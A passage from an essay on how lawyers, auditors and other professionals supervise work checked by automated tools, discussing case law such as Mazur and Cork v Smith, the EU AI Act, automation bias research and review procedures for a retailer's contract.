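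This does not mean that supervisors must inspect everything. In *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered whether staff who are not authorised to practise may carry out litigation tasks under a lawyer's supervision. A lower court had ruled that they could assist an authorised lawyer but not conduct litigation themselves, even under supervision. That ruling would have made many experienced clerks criminals. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had at first argued that a lawyer must approve the documents in every claim before staff issue it.

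The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that an authorised lawyer may delegate any of these tasks, provided she arranges proper supervision and keeps responsibility for them. That includes formal responsibility and the professional duties to act independently, maintain proper standards of work and act in the client's best interests. She will need to approve some work in advance, but for routine work it may be enough to hold regular meetings and check a sample.

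So the law lets a supervising lawyer pass practical responsibility to others. A partner who samples one debt claim in twenty leaves someone else to find the errors in the other nineteen, and the court accepts this if the arrangements suit the risk. However, Lady Justice Andrews added that an unauthorised person who is not in truth acting on the lawyer's behalf commits an offence, whoever's name is on the file.

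The Court of Appeal also reviewed older cases, which make similar distinctions and show that solicitors delegated practical responsibility to subordinates long before they could delegate it to software. In 1883, Lord Blackburn accepted that solicitors could delegate a good deal, but said they could not delegate some things when giving a client their own skill and judgement. *Myers v Elman* (1940) concerned a solicitor who was away from his office for weeks at a time and left litigation to his managing clerk. The House of Lords still held him answerable for the clerk's conduct.

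*Mazur* concerned people rather than software, and drafting the retailer's contract is not litigation, so the decision applies to an automated check only by analogy. A clerk can tell the partner that a case looks odd, but a playbook check reports only on its criteria. Sampling the software's results would test whether it applies those criteria correctly. The partner would have to sample whole contracts to find errors the criteria don't cover. More detailed rules may follow, since the Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* now says that supervision will need further guidance from regulators.

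### Supervision rules for American lawyers and auditors

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt in their own versions, divide the duty to supervise between managers and direct supervisors. Under Rule 5.1, partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to set up measures that ensure the firm's lawyers follow the rules, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers they supervise do so. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for help from nonlawyers, including outside services.

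Under the American rules, a supervisor is responsible for another lawyer's breach only if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to prevent or reduce the harm and failed to act. She can also breach the rules herself by supervising badly. The English rule sounds stricter, because a solicitor stays accountable for work that others do on her behalf. In practice the two may often produce the same result. The partner in *Cork v Smith* did not know that the quotation was false, so under the American rules the question would have been whether he had made reasonable efforts to supervise.

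The association applied these rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory. Managers must set clear policies on generative AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff are trained and comply. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. She need not read them all herself if she has tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found the summaries accurate.

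This is a sensible rule for the tasks the lawyer has tested. If the retailer's partner ran past contracts through the twelve criteria and compared the results with her own, she would learn how far to trust a pass on payment terms, but nothing about maintenance clauses. The opinion also warns lawyers not to rely on a tool alone for tasks that call for professional judgement, and deciding what to do about a seasonal client is such a task.

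Auditors have a more explicit chain of responsibility. Under the PCAOB's supervision standard, AS 1201, the engagement partner is responsible for the audit and for supervising the team, though she may ask experienced team members to help. Whoever reviews the work must evaluate whether the team performed and documented it, whether the work met its objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. Review should be closer when the work is riskier or the staff are less experienced.

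A tool's pass can be evidence for each of these points but cannot settle the last one. Software may show that every sampled invoice matches a delivery note, but the reviewer still has to ask whether matching invoices was the right way to test for sales that never happened. David Menzies, director of practice at the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, drew a similar lesson from *Cork v Smith*. In *AI in practice* (2026), he writes that reviewers must engage with the content of the work and that using AI does not lower the standard of review.

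### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual because it names automation bias. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes being able to stay aware of this bias and to disregard or reverse the system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

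These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Even then, the duties will seldom apply to private legal work. The Act's list covers AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, along with similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It does not cover a firm's checking of a client's contract against a playbook. Article 14 is more likely to apply when the firm hires trainees, because the list includes software that filters job applications.

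The article also calls for awareness of the bias, which is hard to demonstrate. A supplier can put a warning about over-reliance on every report, and the partner can truthfully say she has read it. The junior in *Cork v Smith* received several specific warnings and still sent the letter. Giving overseers enough authority and time would probably do more than making them aware of the bias, but the Act leaves much of that to the organisation using the system.

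### How jurors judge people who override a tool

Rules that make people answer for errors are based on the assumption that those people will take more care to catch errors. People can also respond by making decisions that are easier to defend.

*The Effects of Decision-Aid Use and Reliability on Jurors' Evaluations of Auditor Liability* (Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton, 2002) tested how mock jurors judge an auditor after a failed audit. The auditor had used a decision aid, a program that recommends a judgement from facts about the client, and had either followed its recommendation or overridden it. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors placed less blame on an auditor who had followed it than on one who had overridden it.

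It is partly reasonable for jurors to blame an auditor more for wrongly overriding a reliable tool than for wrongly following it, since an auditor who overrode it has more to explain. But jurors never see the auditors who overrode the same tool and were right, because nobody sues over a good audit. An auditor who knows this has a reason to follow the tool even when she thinks it is wrong.

More recent evidence from radiology supports the same conclusion. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI system had detected the abnormality than when the system had missed it too.

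Neither experiment involved lawyers, and the mock jurors read short descriptions instead of sitting through a trial. The experiments also reflect an American setting. In England, a judge without a jury decides nearly all negligence claims and might be less impressed by the tool. But a partner's caution depends on what she expects to happen, and she can easily imagine how her file would look to an outsider.

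| What the partner did | What the file would show after a claim |
|---|---|
| Dismissed a flag that was right | A written warning that she overruled |
| Acted on a flag that was wrong | A change that the firm's own tool had prompted |
| Accepted a pass that was wrong | A report that the criterion was met |
| Missed an uncovered error | A page of passes, and no warning of any kind |

Only the dismissed flag leaves evidence that the partner knew of the danger. If she mainly wants to protect herself, she will spend her hour resolving flags and writing down her reasons, which leaves less time for page 31. The retailer might well prefer her to put page 31 first. Professional rules discourage this focus on flags, because under *Ayinde* she gets no credit for relying on a tool, but she feels their effect only if someone discovers the error and traces it to her.

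### Bail judges and tennis umpires

Having cover from blame can change what professionals decide in practice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright, examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation based on the defendant's risk score in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, recommending leniency made lenient decisions about 40% more common.

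Albright separates the recommendation from the prediction of risk behind it, so it is hard to attribute the result to judges learning more about the defendant. She argues that the recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can point to the recommendation instead of facing the criticism alone. The data fit this account, though they cannot show why any judge made a decision. In the trial described earlier, risk scores made little overall difference to one judge's decisions, so the effect may depend on the judge, or on whether the software gives a score or an instruction.

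Cover was not necessarily harmful here. Fear of bad headlines may have led judges to detain people they should have released, and the recommendation may have offset that fear. A sensible contract tool could help in the same way. A junior lawyer who is afraid to accept any departure from the client's standard terms might argue over trivial points until a green result made her feel able to stop. But the result covers only what the tool assessed, and she may use it to defend approving the whole contract.

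*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot, Page and Martin, 2024) compares umpires' calls at top tennis tournaments before and after the introduction of Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can overrule a call when a player challenges it. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once the system could expose them, which supports the idea that accountability improves work.

Umpires also became more likely to call a ball in, so they made fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls. A wrong "out" call stops the rally and can take a winning shot away from a player, so having it corrected in front of a crowd is embarrassing. Almog and colleagues estimate that under review, umpires cared roughly twice as much about avoiding a wrong "out" call as a wrong "in" call.

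In a law firm, the trainee's position is more like the umpire's than the partner's is, because the software corrects her draft. She may well make fewer mistakes on the twelve criteria. She might also shift her effort towards the errors the report will flag, and use the playbook's wording even where this client needs something else. The comparison is loose, because an umpire has a fraction of a second to answer one narrow question, the same one Hawk-Eye answers. An umpire who avoids one kind of error also becomes more likely to make the other kind, whereas a trainee with enough time can get both the payment term and the maintenance clause right.

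### Testing the moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what it did. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the technology.

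One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a light suggested to the operators that it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Much of the early blame went to the operators, who had acted on a signal others had designed. A pass can mislead in a similar way if a partner takes "termination: met" to mean that the client can leave every part of the contract on 90 days' notice.

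*Cork v Smith* fits the idea poorly. Both seniors could have read the rule on a free website in a few minutes, and either could have stopped the letter. They later accepted that they should have checked. The closest they came to lacking control was that the junior had not told them about the AI. That excuses them for not suspecting a hallucination on 30 March, but not for failing to check the one quotation on which the letter depended. By 14 April, the court had told the firm that the words did not exist.

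Public blame in the case fell mostly on the people with formal responsibility. The Law Gazette named both seniors in its report, while the junior remained anonymous. The judge observed that public criticism has little effect on someone who hasn't been named, though the junior still faces the SRA's investigation. The judge also wanted the regulator to consider what training the junior had received, which is a question about the firm. The judgment therefore supports Elish's argument less strongly than it would have if it had treated the seniors as the only ones at fault.

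The British breast screening readers described earlier are a better fit. When the AI missed a cancer, they were much more likely to miss it than if they had read the images unaided. A hospital that bought such a system and then disciplined a reader for one of those misses would be blaming her for an error that the purchase had made more likely. She had formal control, since she could still have looked at the whole image, but the tool had made that control harder to use.

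The juror experiments and Albright's study suggest that using a tool can also reduce the blame a person receives. A professional who expects this will defer to the tool more than she should, and one who expects to take all the blame may refuse to use a good tool. Which happens probably depends on whether the person followed the tool and whether a layperson or a regulator assigns the blame.

### Answering for someone else's list

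The retailer's partner owes the client a duty concerning the contract, even if the client's own legal department controls the playbook and she had no say over it. Holding her responsible for a criterion that somebody else forgot can seem unfair, but she had the contract in front of her and could have read page 31. She also knew about the Christmas sales, which whoever wrote the playbook may not have known about.

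This argument for holding her responsible assumes that she could do the job. She needs to know what the list tests, because a report headed "contract review: passed" can lead her to think that it tests everything. She also needs the full draft, enough time to read it, and the power to hold it back. If her firm allows fifteen minutes for each contract and shows her only the flagged terms, she is formally responsible for pages she had no practical chance to examine. Blaming her alone would then be close to what Elish describes, and the people who set that time limit should answer for the error too.

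The existing rules provide some basis for this. Managers have duties under Model Rule 5.1, and under *Ayinde* managing partners can expect to be asked what measures they took. A vendor that overstated what its product checks could also be at fault, although its contract with the firm will often limit what the firm can recover. The client's position depends on what it asked for. If the retailer hired the firm only to compare the draft with its playbook, and understood that the firm would check nothing else, the maintenance clause may fall outside what the firm agreed to do. If the retailer asked whether the contract was safe to sign, it makes little difference where the list came from.

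Spreading responsibility among the partner, a knowledge committee and a software company also creates a risk that each will expect the others to prevent an error, as the two reviewers did in *Cork v Smith*. The professional rules reduce this risk by adding duties for managers without reducing the supervisor's. The retailer can still hold the partner and her firm to the whole contract, and they can argue separately about who wrote the list.

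A partner who doesn't control the list can still report the gap, ask for more time, or refuse to approve the draft. Better review procedures would make this easier. If the firm keeps a record of her requests and its answers, investigators can later distinguish a partner who never looked at page 31 from one who asked for an hour to read it and got fifteen minutes.

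## Review procedures that keep attention on the whole work

A partner who wants to give page 31 a fair reading can change the order in which she reads the draft and the report. Her firm can also change what the report says, ask her a question before she signs, or test the contracts she has approved. Researchers have measured the effects of order and wording, mostly with students and other lay people. The evidence for the other procedures is less direct.

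### Reading the draft before the report

If the partner reads the draft first, she forms a view of the maintenance clause before two flags draw her attention elsewhere. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this order with 20 students who had no medical training. In each condition they searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had added. Of those 100, 60 had a red box correctly marking the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. In one condition, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, the students answered first, then saw the image again with any box and gave a final answer.

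The students missed 21% of the cancers when they answered before seeing the boxes and 29% when the boxes were there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. Answering first helped on images with a misplaced box but made no significant difference on images with no box. A compliance report that flags only clauses other than the faulty one is like an image with a misplaced box, while a page of twelve passes is closer to an image with no box. The experiment therefore gives less support for reading the work before the report when the report is clean.

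Part of the gain may also be an artefact of the scoring. The students only had to say whether a cancer was present, so one who trusted a misplaced box and answered "present" was marked correct. Kunar thinks they tended to trust the boxes on the second look, which took half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first. A partner can't benefit this way, because she has to name the clause.

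Answering first also led the students to miss more cancers when the box was right, 11% rather than 6%, perhaps because they held on to their first answer. A first reading may also be less careful if the reader knows that software will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when they had no software at all.

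In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to legal work. They gave 150 Spanish adults, all lay people, three invented criminal cases with seven witness statements each. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the statements. Half of the participants gave their own judgement before they saw the rating.

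| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, case with the wrong rating | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgement, both cases with a right rating | 35% | 63% |
| Response to the wrong rating, when asked to confirm or change it | 43% | 34% (difference not significant) |

The benefit of judging first faded once people saw the system's wrong rating. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the rating and 32 were right afterwards. Only 10 ended up agreeing with the system, and the remaining 32 settled on "medium". So a partner who reads first should also write down her conclusions before opening the report, and give a reason if she then drops one. The experiment didn't test whether this would keep people from abandoning correct judgments after seeing a wrong rating.

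The main evidence against reading first comes from a randomised trial of 70 American physicians, reported in the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's opinion first scored about 9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference.

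The model alone averaged 87% in this trial, while doctors without it scored 75%, so leaning towards the model's answer usually helped. In Agudo's third case the advice was always wrong, and leaning towards it could only hurt. It makes sense for reviewers to see the tool's output first when the tool answers the same question they do and answers it better. The retailer's playbook check may well meet that condition on payment terms, but it can't on the maintenance clause, which it doesn't assess.

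The order also affects the model. In a sample of cases where the model had been given the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where it hadn't been given any doctor's answers. A partner who uses a language model should therefore give it the facts, such as the Christmas sales, but not share her opinion of the draft until the model has finished.

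According to Kunar, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read a mammogram without detection software before they turn it on. Similarly, in the British audit regulator's example of the board minutes, the auditor reads the minutes as well as the tool's summary, so the summary does not replace a full reading.

### Results at the start or on request

Another way to keep the review from being led by flags is to show them only when the reviewer asks. Kunar tried this in a separate experiment with 19 students, who asked to see the boxes on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, although their false alarm rate fell from 30% to 17%. A partner working late might likewise skip an optional report and lose the tool's help with the twelve terms.

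*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees, most of them software engineers, each reviewed two real code changes. For one change, a language model supplied a summary and a list of possible problems at the start. For the other, it answered only when the reviewer asked. Most preferred the results at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask when they knew the code well or wanted full control of the review.

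The researchers collected opinions and did not count the errors that reviewers found, so the study can't show which arrangement was more accurate. One participant worried that concentrating on the model's suggestions would mean missing something else. He or she proposed a compromise in which the model first summarises what the code does, the reviewer then looks for problems, and the model finally flags any others. For a long contract, the model would first give a neutral outline of the clauses and schedules and leave the flags until later. The outline could help a partner navigate the contract without directing her attention to particular clauses, though it could also leave one out.

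### Warnings and the wording of results

Warning reviewers that the tool makes mistakes would take less work. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested such a warning in three experiments, each with 40 people untrained in reading mammograms. Half of each group read that the red boxes could be wrong, and the other half read that they were very helpful.

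A mild warning that the boxes could make people miss a cancer had no significant effect. A much stronger warning said that the boxes were often wrong and told people to ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read the stronger warning missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms on images with a wrong box. When only a tenth contained one, which is closer to real screening, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. People who read it did not find significantly more of the cancers that had no box in either case.

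The strong warning may also look more effective than it was, because the comparison group was told to use the boxes and that encouragement could explain some of the difference. And a law firm that buys a contract tool can't realistically tell its partners to ignore it. The mild warning is the kind a supplier would print at the foot of a report, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to help much.

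Changing how the software reports its results may work better. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) ran four experiments in which a total of 152 students again looked for rare cancers in mammograms. This time the software placed a message beside the image instead of a box on it. In two of the experiments, a message appeared only when the software flagged a possible cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent".

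The students missed more cancers when every image had a verdict, and their false alarms did not differ significantly. The overall miss rate was lowest when a definite message, "Cancer Present", appeared only on suspicious images. A pass is much like "Cancer Absent", so this is some evidence that passes add to the harm missing flags can do. The evidence is limited because the researchers compared separate groups of students, and because a pass covers one criterion while their message covered a whole image.

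A firm could act on this by leaving the passes off the first page. The partner would see the flags and could open the other results. But a blank space might mean that a term passed, that the software failed to read the schedule, or that no criterion covered the term. The report therefore needs another way to show which terms the software checked.

### Listing what the check did not test

A note that reads "this report does not cover everything" would probably have as little effect as the mild warning. The report could instead list the clauses to which no criterion applied. For the retailer's contract, it might state that the software compared twelve terms with the playbook and that no criterion applied to clause 19, on maintenance. Such a list could keep readers from mistaking a partial summary for a full one, as in the FRC's lease example.

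The evidence for listing the untested clauses is indirect. The list might draw attention to neglected material, as the comment about a rarely checked bug did for Spadini's developers. However, in a forty-page contract it could include most of the clauses, and a partner may skim it. It would also omit the indemnity because a criterion covered it, even though the indemnity would pay this client nothing for lost sales. And it can't name a clause that the contract should contain but doesn't.

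### An open question before approval

Before approving the work, a supervisor can answer an open question such as "Is there anything else wrong with this contract?" The question is meant to counter the leniency that can follow a completed checklist. However, the fault-tree experiment suggests that such a general question would do little, because the tree's "all other problems" branch was just as open and people still overlooked most of what was missing.

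The message that helped Bonner and Majors's junior auditors told them exactly what to get right, so the evidence better supports asking a more specific question. For the retailer, the firm might ask, "What event in the next year would hurt this client most, and which clause deals with it?" A partner who remembers the call will write "losing the system in December" and then has to find the clause. This takes a few minutes if she knows the client, and if she doesn't, she will realize that she needs to call.

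She should answer before she opens the report. Van Rinsum's auditors became more lenient after they completed the list, and someone who has just seen twelve passes may find it easy to write "nothing further". The answer can also become a formality. If it is "late payment" on every file in a quarter, the partners have probably stopped thinking about the question.

### Random samples and planted errors

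If nobody reads a contract closely after it passes the automated check, the firm doesn't know what the check missed. It can find out by choosing some approved contracts at random and having a lawyer read them in full without seeing the check's report. The choice must be random because the firm would learn little about unflagged contracts from a sample of contracts with many flags.

Sample size limits what the firm can learn. If 14% of contracts contain a serious error outside the checklist, as in the earlier illustration, a firm that reads 20 contracts in full has a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. If only 2% do, the chance is 33%, so 20 clean contracts would not show that such errors are rare. These figures assume that the reader finds every error, which is optimistic.

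The SRA and the Court of Appeal already accept sampling for some routine work. A firm would need to read the sampled work in full as well as running the kind of trial the American Bar Association describes, because that trial tests only the tool.

Besides sampling contracts to check their quality, the firm can plant errors to test its reviewers. It inserts a known problem into a draft, sees whether the partner finds it, and removes it before the contract leaves the office. Kunar describes a clinical study in which Evans and colleagues similarly slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into ordinary screening work. Trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time.

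Planting errors might also keep reviewers more alert, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues, which Kunar also summarises, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of displays, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. If 1% of a firm's contracts contain a serious error and the firm plants one in another 5%, its partners will encounter such errors six times as often. It is uncertain whether this would make lawyers better at finding real errors, and if the planted clauses resemble one another, partners may just learn to spot those.

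Someone has to write each planted clause, record it and make sure it never reaches the client. A small number of planted errors also gives only a rough estimate of a partner's detection rate. A partner who finds 12 of 20 has a detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. That is precise enough to show that reviews miss a lot, but not to rank partners.

### Different tasks for successive reviewers

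When two people review the same draft, each may rely on the other to catch mistakes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a study in which four radiologists were second readers for 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. The first opinion came sometimes from another radiologist and sometimes from AI software. The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the software as a wrong one from a colleague, but unadjusted final accuracy was still lower when the first opinion came from the software.

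If lawyers behave in the same way, a colleague's "good to go" may be harder to question than a tool's pass. In *Cork v Smith*, the supervising solicitor did not question the partner's "good to go". One remedy is to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and Kunar and Watson note that disagreements go to arbitration. Kunar also reports an earlier experiment in which two people who searched the same images separately missed fewer cancers than one person did.

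Two full readings are expensive, so a firm may prefer to divide the work. The trainee could resolve the flags and trace every cross-reference, while the partner checks whether the contract suits the retailer. If each found 70% of the errors in their own part, they would find 70% overall, slightly more than the 64% in the earlier illustration of two reviewers who rely on each other. Two independent full readings that each found 70% would together find 91%, but would cost about twice as much.

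Dividing the work helps only if the parts cover the whole contract. For example, a trainee who checks the playbook terms and a partner who considers commercial risk could both miss the twelve-month notice period for hosting. Written assignments, such as "you read every schedule against the main agreement", make gaps in coverage easier to see.

### An owner for the checklist

A firm can use the errors found in samples and reviews to improve the checklist if a named person is responsible for changing it. The SRA's fictional firm with the outdated lease template needed such a person. The checklist's owner would examine each missed error, decide whether a written criterion could have caught it, and check other live contracts for the same problem.

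The owner should also be able to reject a proposed criterion. Suppose she tests one about maintenance on 50 old contracts and it flags 20, but only one flag is justified. At six minutes a flag, checking the flags would take a partner two hours for every 50 contracts. She might narrow the criterion to clients with seasonal sales, or leave the matter to the open question. This procedure addresses only problems that have already happened once, so it can't replace reading. It also adds items faster than it removes them unless the owner reviews the old ones.

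### An hour with the retailer's contract

The partner can combine the best-supported steps in the hour she has. The minutes below are illustrative because the experiments did not time contract reviews.

| Step | Minutes | What it does for the retailer's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Write down what would hurt this client most | 4 | Puts the Christmas weeks on paper |
| Read the draft and every schedule, with the report closed | 35 | Brings her to page 31 and the hosting schedule |
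| List the points to raise and a provisional decision | 3 | Fixes her view of the maintenance clause |
| Open the report and settle the two flags | 8 | Corrects the payment term and rejects the wrong flag |
| Read the text behind the three passes that matter most | 6 | Sets the pass on notice against the twelve months |
| Compare the result with the first list, explain any point she drops, and decide | 4 | Keeps the passes from talking her out of her objection |

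The reviewer checks the data protection flag faster than usual because she has just read the schedule headed "Information security". She should still write down her reason for rejecting it, because Kunar's students dismissed more correct marks when they had given their own answers first.

Thirty-five minutes for forty pages is about 52 seconds a page, about the same as for the unflagged pages in the earlier example of a review led by flags. By reading first, she reaches page 31 with December in mind and before she has seen which clauses the report treats as important, but she has no extra time for the page. If the contract is unusually valuable or unfamiliar, she needs more than an hour.

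### Whether reading first gives up the saving

A managing partner could object that the firm bought the tool so that its lawyers would not have to read everything. This objection combines the time needed to read the whole draft with the time added by changing the order of review. Changing the order adds little time if the partner was going to read the whole draft anyway. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, or about 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the six doctors who had not followed the instructions were excluded, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and statistically significant.

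Reading the whole draft takes more time. At 35 minutes each, 100 contracts take about 58 hours to read. In the earlier illustration, comparing every criterion by hand took 60 hours, while resolving only the flags from the automated check took about 17.

| Partner's old practice | Hours per 100 contracts before the tool | Hours with the tool and a full reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every contract and checked every criterion | 118 | 75 | Saves 43 |
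| Checked the criteria without reading the rest | 60 | 75 | Adds 15 |

The tool still saves time for a partner who always read the contracts in full, because she no longer has to do the tedious comparison herself. Full reading is new work for a partner who never did it, and the firm has to justify that work by the errors it finds.

Suppose that a partner who reads every contract in full finds half of the serious errors that the checklist does not cover, and that a partner who opens only the flags finds none of them. If 14 contracts in 100 contain such an error, full reading finds seven and takes about eight hours per error found. If only one in 100 does, it takes about 117 hours per error found. Eight hours is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a clause that could stop the retailer's business in December. For a batch of short, standard confidentiality agreements, the firm would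 do better to read a random sample, which it could also use to estimate whether its own error rate is closer to 14 in 100 or one in 100.
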